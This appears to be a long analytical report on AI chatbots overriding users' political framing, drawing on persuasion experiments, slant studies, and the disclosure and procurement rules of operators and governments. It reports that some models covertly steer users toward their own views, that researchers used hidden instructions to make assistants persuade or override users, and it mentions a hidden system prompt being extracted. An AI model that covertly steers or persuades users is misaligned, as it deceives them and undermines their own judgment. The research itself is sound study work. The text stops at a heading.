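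The Post used a system prompt that limited answers to 30 words, and Anthropic objected that Claude generally has more space to include context. That is fair, but Gemini usually fitted both sides into 30 words, so the limit did not force one-sided answers. Gemini's approach had a drawback, though, because it gave both sides even on whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. OpenAI and Google also said they could not reproduce some of the results, although the Post asked every question five times and found the answers fairly stable.

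The results for the two models with a right-wing reputation are the most relevant to override. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it gave wholly left-leaning ones more often still. Arya, from the right-wing social network Gab, was supposedly "built with Christian values and conservative principles", and it offered a left-leaning argument 12 times as often as a right-leaning one. If the operator's politics simply filled the space, these two models should have leaned right. (Grok 4.7 did favour Republicans when Convovo made it choose candidates with web search on, so its lean depends a lot on the task.)

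The Post took its questions from Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall. In their study, Americans saw nearly all of 24 models as left-leaning on most questions, and both Democrats and Republicans saw this lean. But the researchers caution in *Measuring Perceived Slant* that people sometimes see a political slant in objective facts. A model that reports the scientific consensus on climate change may strike some readers as left-wing without misleading anyone.

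The evidence supports a modified version of the charge that the operator's views replace the user's. Sometimes the operator's chosen politics do replace the user's framing, as they did under some of Grok's July prompts. More often, the replacement is a political lean that most leading models share and that no operator openly chose. This may be less sinister, but it is no better for a user who wanted an impartial answer.

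### Whether the model's view reaches the user

A model can favor one side of a question and keep that preference out of its advice. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They first forced six models to take a side on 220 contested questions, 50 of them about public policy. Then, in new conversations, they asked the models to argue for a given side, or to help a user who already leaned one way think the question through.

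Two other models scored each reply from −4 to +4, with positive scores favoring the side the tested model had picked. Each question produced one score when the user leaned towards the model's side and another when the user leaned against it. The average of the two shows the influence of the model's own view, and half the difference shows the influence of the user's. If a model scores +4 and −4, the average is 0 and half the difference is 4, so it follows the user completely. If it scores +3 and +1, the average is 2 and half the difference is 1, so its own view has more influence than the user's.

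All six models could argue either side at nearly full strength, which means that their own positions did not prevent them from writing a good debate speech. They behaved very differently when helping someone think through a policy question:

- GPT-5.6 Terra, Ministral 14B and Qwen3.8-27B mostly followed the user's lean.
- Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B reached no verdict in about 88% of their replies.
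- Grok 4.6 moved towards its own view.

These are close to the three positions on user framing, and Grok comes closest to override. It gave a verdict in nearly every reply to the hypothetical questions across all subjects, but presented a view as its own in only 1% of them. When Claude criticised the user's position, it disclosed a view of its own 42% of the time. Pradhan and colleagues describe the general pattern as covert steering. That term is a little strong for Grok, because its verdicts are open and readers can see that someone has made a judgment. However, the replies leave out that the judgment is Grok's own and that another model might reach the opposite one.

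A model may also have a view that it doesn't state. When forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Claude on 4%. Ministral followed users almost perfectly on policy, but the researchers could still read the model's own side from its internal activity with 88% accuracy, compared with 53% for a simple baseline. These results don't establish where the views came from. Pradhan and colleagues attribute the differences between the models to training, but they did not test whether Grok's conclusions matched Musk's.

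### Why a shared slant is worse than scattered errors

Users also distort answers, but in different directions. An operator's slant is worse partly because it pushes everyone the same way.

Suppose 1,000 people each ask a model how much revenue a tax would raise, and the answers have a typical error (standard deviation) of 10%. If the errors are independent, the answers that are too high mostly offset those that are too low, and the average has a typical error of 10% divided by the square root of 1,000, or about 0.3%.

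Now suppose the errors are slightly correlated because all the answers come from the same model. The correlation, written ρ, is 0 when errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. Adding up n errors, each with variance σ², gives a total variance of nσ² from the errors themselves and n(n − 1)ρσ² from the pairs that move together. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

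The average of k independent judgments has a variance of σ²/k. Setting the two equal shows how many independent judgments the correlated ones are worth:

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For 1,000 judgments with a correlation of 0.1, this is 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.1) = 1,000 / 100.9, or about 10. The typical error of the average is now about 3.2%, ten times what it was.

| Number of judgments | Worth if ρ = 0 | Worth if ρ = 0.01 | Worth if ρ = 0.1 | Worth if ρ = 0.5 |
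|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 10 | 2.0 |

Asking more people barely helps, because k cannot exceed 1/ρ. A correlation of 0.1 means that a tenth of the variance in the errors comes from a common source, such as a line in the system prompt. Averaging removes the other nine-tenths but not the common part.

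The correlations here are invented, and users' errors are not independent. People borrow loaded phrases from the same parties and broadcasters, so their framings can also push many answers the same way. Even when errors cancel out across users, the model has still misled the individuals it flattered. In the calculation, a shared slant does more damage to what the public believes on average, but not necessarily to each user.

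If people use several models whose errors point in different directions, more of those errors cancel, which is a reason to want models that differ. A right-leaning Grok might therefore improve the overall mix while most other models lean left, even if its own answers are no more accurate. Buyl and colleagues argue on similar grounds that regulators should focus more on preventing monopolies than on enforcing neutrality.

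### Whether an open instruction is easier to check

Every model starts with a lean, so an operator could reply that the charge applies to everyone, and that a slant is at least easier to find in a published instruction than in training. The Grok record gives this some support. Users caught the February instruction because they could read it, and xAI deleted it quickly. The Times could compare prompts from different dates because copies existed. Outsiders can't do the same with training data or with the ratings that shaped a model's behavior.

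A slant from training can be very hard to notice. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* describes how a model can add caveats to one side's arguments or examine one side's claims more strictly. Each choice may be defensible on its own, and the bias becomes visible only when someone compares many answers. Asking the model to explain itself may not help. For one test in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), researchers told GPT-3.5-turbo to answer political questions as a partisan and never to mention that identity. The identity influenced the model's answers, but its stated reasoning never revealed this. GPT-3.5-turbo is old, but newer models can presumably follow such an instruction at least as well.

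Publishing an instruction helps only if the published text is complete, and the text published for Grok was incomplete. xAI blamed the July outputs partly on the line about not being afraid to offend, but Willison pointed out that this line was missing from xAI's published prompt history. Convovo also found that its requests to Grok included text it could not see.

Even with the full text of an operator's instructions, readers can't tell how they will affect a model's answers. Nobody could have predicted from "politically incorrect" that Grok's answers would move right on government and left on abortion, so someone had to test it to find out. An instruction is most useful to readers when it names the political lean. If users know that an operator told a model to argue as a conservative, they can discount its answers. xAI told Grok to be truth-seeking and non-partisan, which gives users no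 reason to discount its answers.

Disclosing a model's political lean isn't enough if the disclosure is wrong. Gab openly said it wanted Arya to be conservative, but in the Post's test Arya mostly gave left-leaning arguments. Someone who relied on Gab's statement to adjust for a conservative bias would have adjusted in the wrong direction.

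## Whether slanted answers change people's opinions

A slanted answer does little political damage if its readers keep the opinions they already had. Researchers have run many experiments on this, but a lot of them instruct a model to persuade people and measure how far it succeeds. When a model drops a user's one-word limit and gives its own conclusion, the user raised the topic and nobody told the model to persuade them. The best evidence on overriding a user's framing therefore comes from experiments on incidental slant. The persuasion experiments mainly show how much an operator could change opinions if it tried.

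### Writing with an opinionated assistant

In an early study, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without suggestions. The rest saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for one side. The suggestions tended to follow the writer's view when it opposed that side, so the researchers inserted a second hidden instruction before each writer's latest sentence. This in effect made the model override the writer's position without notice.

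People who wrote with an assistant that favoured social media were about twice as likely to argue for it as people who wrote alone. In a survey afterwards, 45% of them said social media was good for society, against 35% of those who wrote alone. This was a shift of 0.22 standard deviations. An assistant critical of social media shifted opinion by 0.19 standard deviations in the other direction. If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.2 standard deviations moves someone from the 50th percentile to about the 58th.

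The survey came shortly after the writing, so it doesn't show how long the change lasted. The experiment is also more relevant to drafting than to answering questions. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that people may infer their opinions partly from what they have just written, which can't happen to someone who only reads a reply. In a newer experiment, summarised in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues*, an interactive assistant influenced people more than similar suggestions shown as plain text, which supports this explanation.

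### Slanted answers to ordinary questions

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, studied a setting closer to everyday use. They had 299 Democrats and Republicans chat with a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that had a hidden liberal slant, a hidden conservative slant or no added slant. In one task, participants asked about obscure topics such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. About 81% of the opening questions were "What is it?", and only about 6% of participants sought the model's opinion, so the slant reached people who had mostly asked for information.

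On topics that conservatives usually support, Democrats who used the conservative model became more favourable than those who used the neutral one, and Republicans who used the liberal model became less favourable. On topics that liberals usually support, the liberal model had no more effect than the neutral one, because the neutral model also moved both parties in a liberal direction.

In the other task, each participant played a mayor dividing money between education, welfare, public safety and veterans. The model commented on a first draft of the budget, and nearly half the participants asked the model what it would do. Democrats who used the conservative model took an average of 5.7% of the budget away from education, and Republicans who used the liberal one took 6.6% away from public safety. The slanted models used much the same rhetorical techniques as the neutral one but emphasised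 different considerations, such as citizens' safety or a more equal society. Fisher and colleagues used GPT-3.5, which is an old model, and measured only the immediate effect.

A chatbot's slant can affect people's decisions without being openly partisan. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 people decided whether to change US defence spending. Those whose chatbot framed the issue in terms of particular values made different choices from those with a neutral chatbot.

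In these studies, researchers chose the slant. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) also tested GPT-4o's default summaries of historical events against Wikipedia's, with 1,912 readers. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) reports that even these default summaries, which nobody intended to be persuasive, influenced readers' social and political opinions, though the researchers call the effects modest. The default summaries are the purest example of slant left by training, and the result suggests that this slant has some influence even when a user asks a plain historical question.

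*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) includes a preliminary test that is perhaps the closest match to an override. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that either presented it favourably or weighed its benefits and drawbacks. Among the 2,922 who answered the survey, the favourable chatbot moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations compared with the balanced one. The test is relevant because it compared a model that leans with one that gives no verdict, and because participants already had the topic in front of them, as a user who asks a political question does. But few people hold their views about social media as firmly as their views about abortion, so the effect on a more partisan topic could be smaller.

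### Models with orders to persuade

Effects are much larger when the model is set up to persuade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average setup moved people 9.4 points towards the position the model argued for. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start.

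Models were most persuasive when they used facts, or what looked like facts. Models told to provide information moved people's opinions 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point.

This reduced accuracy. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive setups, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. People don't seem to have been persuaded because the claims were false. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it produced more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model that has to supply many facts quickly may get more of them wrong.

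Chatbots shift people's views of candidates less than their views of policies. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes 2025 experiments by Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the candidate the model supported rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100. One of the researchers told Science in Poland that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points. Another, David Rand, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect" but was substantially bigger than would be expected from campaign advertisements. The shift reached double digits on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, where party loyalty probably mattered less.

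Models have since become more persuasive than professional persuaders, at least in text. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), elite debaters, four of them world champions, researched their issues in advance and competed for cash prizes. AI moved people's opinions 4.6 points further than they did. The debaters matched the AI only after they were coached and it was restricted to human typing speed and about 55 words per message. The restricted AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37, but still moved opinions by nearly 10 points.

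These results complicate the case for override. If people are persuaded mostly by facts, a bare "Israel" should persuade very few of them, and a long answer with searches and a comparison table should persuade more. A model that ignores a one-word limit may therefore become both more informative and more influential, even without a conversation. Based on comparisons in the 2025 study, a single 200-word message written to persuade moved readers by about 7 points. None of these experiments compared a one-word verdict with a reasoned one, so the size of the difference is unknown.

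### How long the change lasts

Most of the effect fades, but some of it can last for months.

| Experiment | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues, chats about social media | Three weeks | 60% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), GPT-4o on policy | One month | 36% to 42% |
| Lin and colleagues, American voters | One month | About a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), AI on policy | Five to ten months | 14% |

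In the last study, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect became too small to detect. A three-week change in opinion is long enough to matter if someone asks a chatbot about a referendum in the final days of the campaign.

### Whether laboratory results overstate the danger

Researchers paid participants in most of these studies to hold a political conversation that many would never have started. In Lin's experiments, as Nature Asia notes, people also knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Outside a study, people can change the subject, hear the other side on television or close the chat.

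Velez and colleagues tested this objection. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. All of them used the ordinary version for the first four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group used a version that quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever this fit naturally into the conversation. The others kept the ordinary version, and at the end some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

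Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. Support for a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month changed by about 1 percentage point after the hidden persuasion and 21 points after the open conversation, and the 1-point change could easily have been chance.

The hidden version had few openings to bring up basic income. It did so in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. But this rarity explains only part of the result. Among people who did receive an argument because of the treatment, the estimated effect was 0.068, less than a fifth of that of the open conversation. The remarks were short, and people whose conversations offered more openings were no more persuaded.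 Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect grew over time.

This is good evidence that a company could not quietly change its users' opinions by adding one line to a system prompt. It is less reassuring about override, because the chatbot had to work basic income into conversations about other things, whereas someone who asks "Yes or no, did the minimum-wage rise cut employment?" has already chosen the topic, and the model can devote the whole reply to it. The effect of a slanted override probably lies between 0.034 and 0.36, and the most useful single figure here is the 0.17 from the social media test.

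### How many people ask about elections

Between 8% and 40% of American adults have used AI for election information, depending on the survey question. The Algorithms+Elections Project takes the lower figure from Pew Research and the higher one from a report by NCoC and the Carter Center. Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* gives 10% to 15%. Respondents may not count the AI summaries in search engines, which 65% of Americans say they see at least sometimes.

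These figures are shares of people. The share of conversations about the election is far smaller, because someone who asks about it once may ask about other subjects a hundred times. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in late September 2026. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues in general. Only about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. For every conversation that asked Claude whom to vote for, several hundred touched on politics in some other way. A slant in ordinary explanations therefore has many more chances to influence people than a forced choice between candidates does.

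The table gives a rough calculation of how many voters per million would switch to a candidate if every chatbot leaned towards that candidate. The 1% column uses the estimate for hidden persuasion on basic income, and the 5% column uses an invented, more pessimistic figure.

| Voters who ask a chatbot about the election | If 1% of them switch | If 5% of them switch |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 800 | 4,000 |
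| 15% | 1,500 | 7,500 |
| 40% | 4,000 | 20,000 |

Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so 800 switches change the margin by 1,600 votes, or 0.16 percentage points. That would decide only a very close race, but 20,000 switches would change the margin by 4 points. Even the figures in the lower column may be too high, because many of these people only want to know where to vote, and most voters are more attached to their party than to an opinion on basic income. The assumption that answers all lean the same way is also doubtful, since Grok and GPT favoured opposite parties in Convovo's test and ChatGPT's memory pulled answers slightly towards each user's own side.

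### Whether a balanced tool helps

If slanted answers can move people, balanced ones might help them decide for themselves. Stanford researchers built an AI voter guide on nonpartisan data from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections, and tested it during the 2024 campaign in a preregistered experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. People with the guide reported a stronger intention to vote and less hostility towards the other party than people who used their preferred source of election information. They also chose candidates who more closely matched their own policy preferences.

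That last result is the most interesting for the no-verdict position because it measures success by the voter's values, not by whether anyone moved left or right. It also suggests a model can help an undecided voter without choosing a candidate. However, Stanford's summary gives no effect sizes, and people who intend to vote don't always do so. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of balance. The guide may have done well because it had good data or could answer follow-up questions, and a slanted guide with the same data might have increased turnout just as much.

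Users rated the guide as accurate, trustworthy and unbiased, but such ratings are weak evidence that it was. Most people who wrote with Jakesch's one-sided assistant also called its suggestions balanced and reasonable.

Balanced tools can also change people's minds. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), a small study of 83 people, found that 59% of those whose chatbot always disagreed with them changed their opinion. So did 31% of those with a balanced chatbot, about the same share as with one that always agreed. Every participant talked to a chatbot, so it is unclear how many would have changed their minds anyway. Changing one's mind after a fair account of both sides is fine, so an operator that wants balance shouldn't treat every change of opinion as a failure.

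### Whether noticing a slant protects people

Many users don't notice a slant, particularly one they agree with. Only 10% of the people whose views Jakesch's assistant supported noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those it contradicted. Fisher and colleagues didn't tell participants that their model might be biased, and 54% of those who used a slanted version identified the bias afterwards. In the eight-week experiment, users of the hidden persuader rated it about an eighth of a point more biased, on a five-point scale, than other users rated theirs. They were also a little less willing to recommend it, so a company that tried this might lose some customers.

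People also can't easily tell which claims to reject. In the 2026 contests with debaters, the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to how strongly people felt their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with people feeling they had learned a lot.

Noticing the bias may not protect people much from its influence. Fisher and colleagues found that participants who recognised the bias shifted their views about as much as those who didn't. This is suggestive at best, because the sample was small and the participants who spotted the bias may have differed from the rest in other ways. However, participants who said they knew more about AI than most people seemed somewhat less affected on a few measures.

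Warnings about bias have had mixed results. In the newer co-writing study that beSpacific summarises, telling people about the assistant's bias made no difference, whether before or after they used it. But in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, a study of 2,144 people, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found that a model was 28% less persuasive to participants who were told it was biased against their own party. Perhaps this warning worked better because it specified which side the model was biased against and gave people a reason to feel targeted.

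A warning of this kind also gives people a reason to resist everything the model tells them, including what is true. Someone who hears that a chatbot is biased against their party may reasonably discount its opinion of a wealth tax, but may also ignore it when it corrects them about the date of the election.

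## Who may set the rule and what users should be told

Telling a user how the model handled their request, for example that it ignored their one-word limit, is usually more useful than a general warning about bias. But disclosure doesn't settle whether the operator should have instructed the model to do this. An operator can tell its own product to do almost anything, but for an override to be legitimate, a user who knew about the instruction should also have good reason to accept it.

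### What people expect from different products

Who may set the rule and what users should be told depend heavily on what the product is for. Suppose four operators each tell their model that it may set aside limits users put on political questions.

| Product | What users probably expect | An override they could accept | An override they could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose chatbot | Help with whatever they ask | Adding a sentence when the format would make the answer false | Swapping a requested speech for the operator's opinion |
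| A campaign's assistant | Advocacy for the candidate | Declining to write the opponent's speech | Posing as a neutral voter guide |
| A news site's assistant | The outlet's reporting and standards | Declining to name the better candidate | Pushing a line the outlet would not print under its own name |
| A classroom tool | Help with learning | Asking for the student's reasons before answering | Arguing students out of their politics |

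These expectations are guesses. Some people may have chosen Grok because they wanted a blunt model that argues back.

A campaign has the most freedom to be partisan, because visitors to a candidate's website know whose views they are getting, but that freedom should have limits. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) prohibits any operator from having a model write material designed to manipulate the political views of a particular person or demographic group. One example is a letter aimed at 32-year-old Black men to win their support for abortion bans. OpenAI's usage policies at the time also prohibited political campaigning, so a campaign would have needed another company's model.

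Teachers often refuse to give students the answer they want, and students know why. Users can turn on a "study mode" in ChatGPT that works this way. In *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, Willison describes getting the model to print the mode's instructions, which include a line in capitals telling it not to do the user's work. A civics tool asked "Yes or no, should 16-year-olds vote?" could likewise ask the student for a reason on each side before answering. But students rarely choose their school's software and can't easily stop using it, so parents and teachers should be able to read its instructions.

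A general-purpose chatbot has no specific purpose, such as teaching or persuading, that its operator could cite to justify overriding a user's framing. The same person may want a campaign speech in the morning and an accurate statistic in the afternoon, and never agreed to be taught or persuaded. Operators of these chatbots therefore have the weakest case for a broad override such as xAI's line.

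### OpenAI's promise about its own products

OpenAI makes a similar distinction between its own products and other people's. In March 2026, it described a commitment to "never use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity" in products such as ChatGPT. OpenAI itself adds these messages. The Model Spec also promises users of these products "transparency into the important rules and reasons" behind a model's behaviour.

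The commitment is narrower than it might seem. The word "intentionally" excludes instructions that tilt answers by accident, as xAI's edits apparently did when they moved Grok to the left on abortion. The commitment also covers only "system messages," not training, though OpenAI has other rules for training. Outsiders can't directly check whether OpenAI keeps the commitment, because it does not publish ChatGPT's system prompts.

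Parts of hidden prompts sometimes leak. In August 2025, a user extracted what appeared to be a hidden prompt from GPT-5's developer interface. It set the default level of detail at 3 out of 10 and told the model to follow any length the user or developer requested. Willison thought the text was probably accurate but could not confirm it. If it is genuine, OpenAI's hidden instruction let users override it on length, whereas xAI's let Grok overrule users.

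OpenAI encourages, but doesn't require, outside developers to follow the same principles, because these "may not make sense in all cases". That is reasonable for a debating app, which could hardly work if every answer had to be balanced. OpenAI adds that users can always get a transparent experience from its own products, but this only helps people who already suspect a slant.

OpenAI is stricter about disclosure when a government causes the change. If local law requires a model to leave something out, the model must tell the user in each affected response what kind of information it removed and why. It must also identify anything it added. A business that instructs the model to oppose affirmative action has no comparable duty, although users are less likely to guess that such an instruction exists.

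### Telling users that their request was not followed

OpenAI illustrates its general rule for conflicting instructions with an example about units. An operator tells the model to answer only in metric, and a user asks how far away the sun is in miles. The model should briefly say that it can't answer in miles, then give the distance as about 150 million kilometres. Refusing outright breaks the rule because it is unhelpful, and giving the distance in kilometres without comment breaks it because OpenAI considers that misleading.

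An accurate, clearly labelled figure can still mislead, because the user can't tell whether the model missed the word "miles", made a mistake or is following an instruction. They may ask again and get the same reply. A brief explanation saves them the trouble and lets them look elsewhere.

The same rule works for a political question. Suppose an operator forbids one-word verdicts, and a user writes, "Is a wealth tax a good idea? One word." A silent override might be:

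"A wealth tax can raise money from people whose fortunes produce little taxable income. But several European countries repealed theirs, partly because the taxes raised little and were costly to run."

A disclosed override needs only one more sentence:

"I can't answer this in one word. A wealth tax can raise money from people whose fortunes produce little taxable income. But several European countries repealed theirs, partly because they raised little and were costly to run."

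"I can't" is not quite frank, because the model could easily give a one-word answer but the operator has told it not to. OpenAI prefers this vagueness and wants the model to acknowledge a conflict in broad terms without explicitly referring to its instructions. "This service doesn't give one-word answers to political questions" would be just as short, and it would tell the user that the service made the choice and that another service might answer differently.

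OpenAI also gives an example in which the user assigns the model a side, although OpenAI doesn't present it as a case of disclosure. A 41-year-old father of two daughters says he is thinking of voting for Candidate X and asks the model to change his view. OpenAI's rule against targeted persuasion prevents the model from tailoring its case to him. The model tells him this, so he knows what its answer leaves out, and then offers neutral information and the general arguments for Candidate Y.

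The model does not have to reveal the conflict if the operator marks its instructions as confidential, which is a large exception to the rule. For such cases, OpenAI ranks the model's options from best to worst as a good answer, a refusal, a lie of omission, a lie of commission, and revealing the confidential information. An operator could therefore remove the model's duty to disclose by adding "this instruction is confidential" to a line like xAI's.

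OpenAI also doesn't seem to apply the rule consistently. The model must not "quietly apply" an operator's instructions when they materially change its response and this would mislead the user. An instruction to oppose affirmative action surely meets both conditions when someone sincerely asks what the model believes, yet OpenAI's approved reply doesn't mention it. OpenAI may see no conflict because the user asked for an opinion and received one, but this user can't tell that anything has changed, as they could if they got kilometres instead of miles.

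Users can at least ask a model about its restrictions. In another example, an operator forbids the word "delve" without making the instruction confidential. If a user asks whether the model is allowed to use the word, it should admit that it isn't. By the same logic, a model should answer truthfully if someone asks, "Are you allowed to give one-word answers about politics?" But few people will think to ask unless the first answer has already made them suspicious.

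### What a published prompt achieves

xAI relied on publication instead. When it began publishing Grok's prompts in May 2025, Neowin, a technology news site, described this as the first time a frontier AI company had made such prompts public. In fact Anthropic had been publishing the prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024.

xAI's July 2025 prompt told Grok not to mention its instructions "unless the user explicitly asks for them". Users could read the line on political framing on GitHub or by asking Grok, but Grok did not have to say when it was applying it. OpenAI takes nearly the opposite approach. Its models should signal a conflict but keep the operator's text private by default. Journalists and researchers get more from the text, but ordinary users probably get more from the signal, because few of them will search a code repository before asking a political question.

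The published text can be very informative when it is up to date. In mid-July, xAI posted the changes that were meant to stop Grok from searching for Elon Musk's opinions, and Willison (2025) could quote the new lines and link to the edits. Anthropic's archive allows similar checks over a longer period. Willison had a coding agent turn it into a dated series of files, which made it easy to see the changes between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Readers can also see what Anthropic tells Claude about the company's own dispute over export controls, in which it has an obvious interest. But the archive leaves out the descriptions of Claude's tools.

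Publishing a model's instructions is much less useful when the published version lags behind the deployed one. A user who checks the repository and finds no political instruction may conclude that there isn't one, and trust a slanted answer more than if xAI had published nothing. The wording that xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts was missing from its published history. Yet xAI's Igor Babuschkin had said, in a since-deleted post that Willison reproduced, that people who use Grok ought to be able to read its instructions.

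An outdated record can still help people reconstruct what happened. They discovered that the blamed wording was missing only because they could compare it with a published history. But such a record doesn't help someone who wants to know today why Grok ignored their one-word limit.

Willison suggested that xAI should update the repository automatically whenever it deploys a new prompt. An operator could also show a version number beside each answer that links to the exact prompt used. Users would still have to trust the operator to link to the right prompt, unless an outside auditor had access to the live system.

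### What the US government requires of its suppliers

Private companies have mostly decided for themselves what to disclose, but the US government now sets conditions when it is the customer. On 23 July 2025, ten days after the line on user framing appeared in Grok's prompt, President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires language models that federal agencies buy to follow two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The wording is close to xAI's "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint", though this may be a coincidence.

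Under the neutrality principle, developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". A federal employee who asks for a speech making the case for a carbon tax has prompted the judgments in it, so the model can write it. If the employee asks for a one-word answer about the tax and the model instead argues for it at length because its developer favours it, the employee raised the subject but didn't ask for the argument. It is doubtful that publishing the system prompt on GitHub would make the developer's judgments "readily accessible" to a user who has never heard of the file.

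Budget director Russell Vought issued the detailed guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), on 11 December 2025. It requires agencies to put the principles into new contracts for language models, and into existing ones where practicable. Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a model card or similar summary, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

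Agencies may ask for more if the planned use warrants it. They can request system prompts, particularly instructions on how the model responds when information is incomplete, contradictory or "subject to individual interpretation". xAI's line on subjective political questions is one such instruction. Agencies can also ask for bias tests, such as pairs of political prompts, and for any prompts or filters that a reseller has added. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can terminate the contract.

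The agency that buys the model receives this information, but the guidance doesn't require the agency to share it with the model's users. The guidance also doesn't regulate AI products outside government, so someone using Grok at home has no right under it to learn about an override.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and implementation has been uneven. The Department of Energy (2026) sent a letter on the principles that May. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the Pentagon issued templates for solicitations and contracts on 20 October, with a memo that called compliance mandatory. Pentagon buyers can adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase.

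The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's buying, has moved away from the original language. Technology companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to its draft clause, and the "unbiased AI principles" were among the complaints (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final clause, which took effect on 19 October 2026, mostly drops that term, along with the ban on partisan judgments (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Vendors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. They also have seven days to report a material change that makes a model's output more biased.

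The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". That test favours a model that answers as asked over one that overrides the user's framing. A partisan speech is solicited if an employee requested it, but an opinion given in place of a requested one-word answer probably is not.

Vought's guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget director extends it. The GSA clause stays in force until the agency withdraws it or replaces it with a formal rule.

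### Missouri and the ranking of presidents

In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, challenged the content of chatbots' answers. Someone had asked several chatbots to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism, and some had put Trump last. Bailey wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta to demand internal documents, including any on how they suppressed or curated information. His letters suggested that the companies might have deceived consumers by presenting their products as sources of unbiased fact.

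Ranking presidents on antisemitism forces a choice without an agreed measure, since a president's record could include speeches, appointments, policy towards Israel or the number of attacks on Jews during the term. The models that produced a ranking did what the user asked, but Bailey treated the result as a false statement about history. Microsoft also received a letter, although its Copilot had reportedly declined to rank the presidents.

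Openly setting aside the user's framing would have been easier to defend than either response. The model could have answered that any ranking depends on the criteria used, and then described each president's record. But if a company adopts this practice because an official disliked a ranking, it has let the official influence its product, even if the new answer is better.

The inquiry's outcome is unclear. Bailey left office that September to join the FBI. A lawsuit would have faced a serious First Amendment objection, because American courts generally protect opinions about politicians. How far that protection extends to a model's output is less settled.

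### Rules in Europe and the states

No European rule seems to deal directly with overriding a user's political framing. The closest is Measure 7.1 of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Future of Life Institute quotes. It requires a company that signs the code's safety chapter to describe how it intends its model to operate. The description must cover the model's principles, how it prioritises instructions, the topics on which it should refuse, and the system prompt. A line like xAI's would belong there, but the description is part of a report to the EU's AI Office, and users have no general right to see it.

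American states have come closest to requiring this kind of disclosure with their rules about bots. A California law in force since 2019 prohibits using a bot to influence someone's vote while deceiving them about whether it is a bot. A campaign's assistant would have to identify itself as a machine, but the law would not require it to disclose that it had dropped the user's request for both sides.

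### Whether official neutrality is neutral

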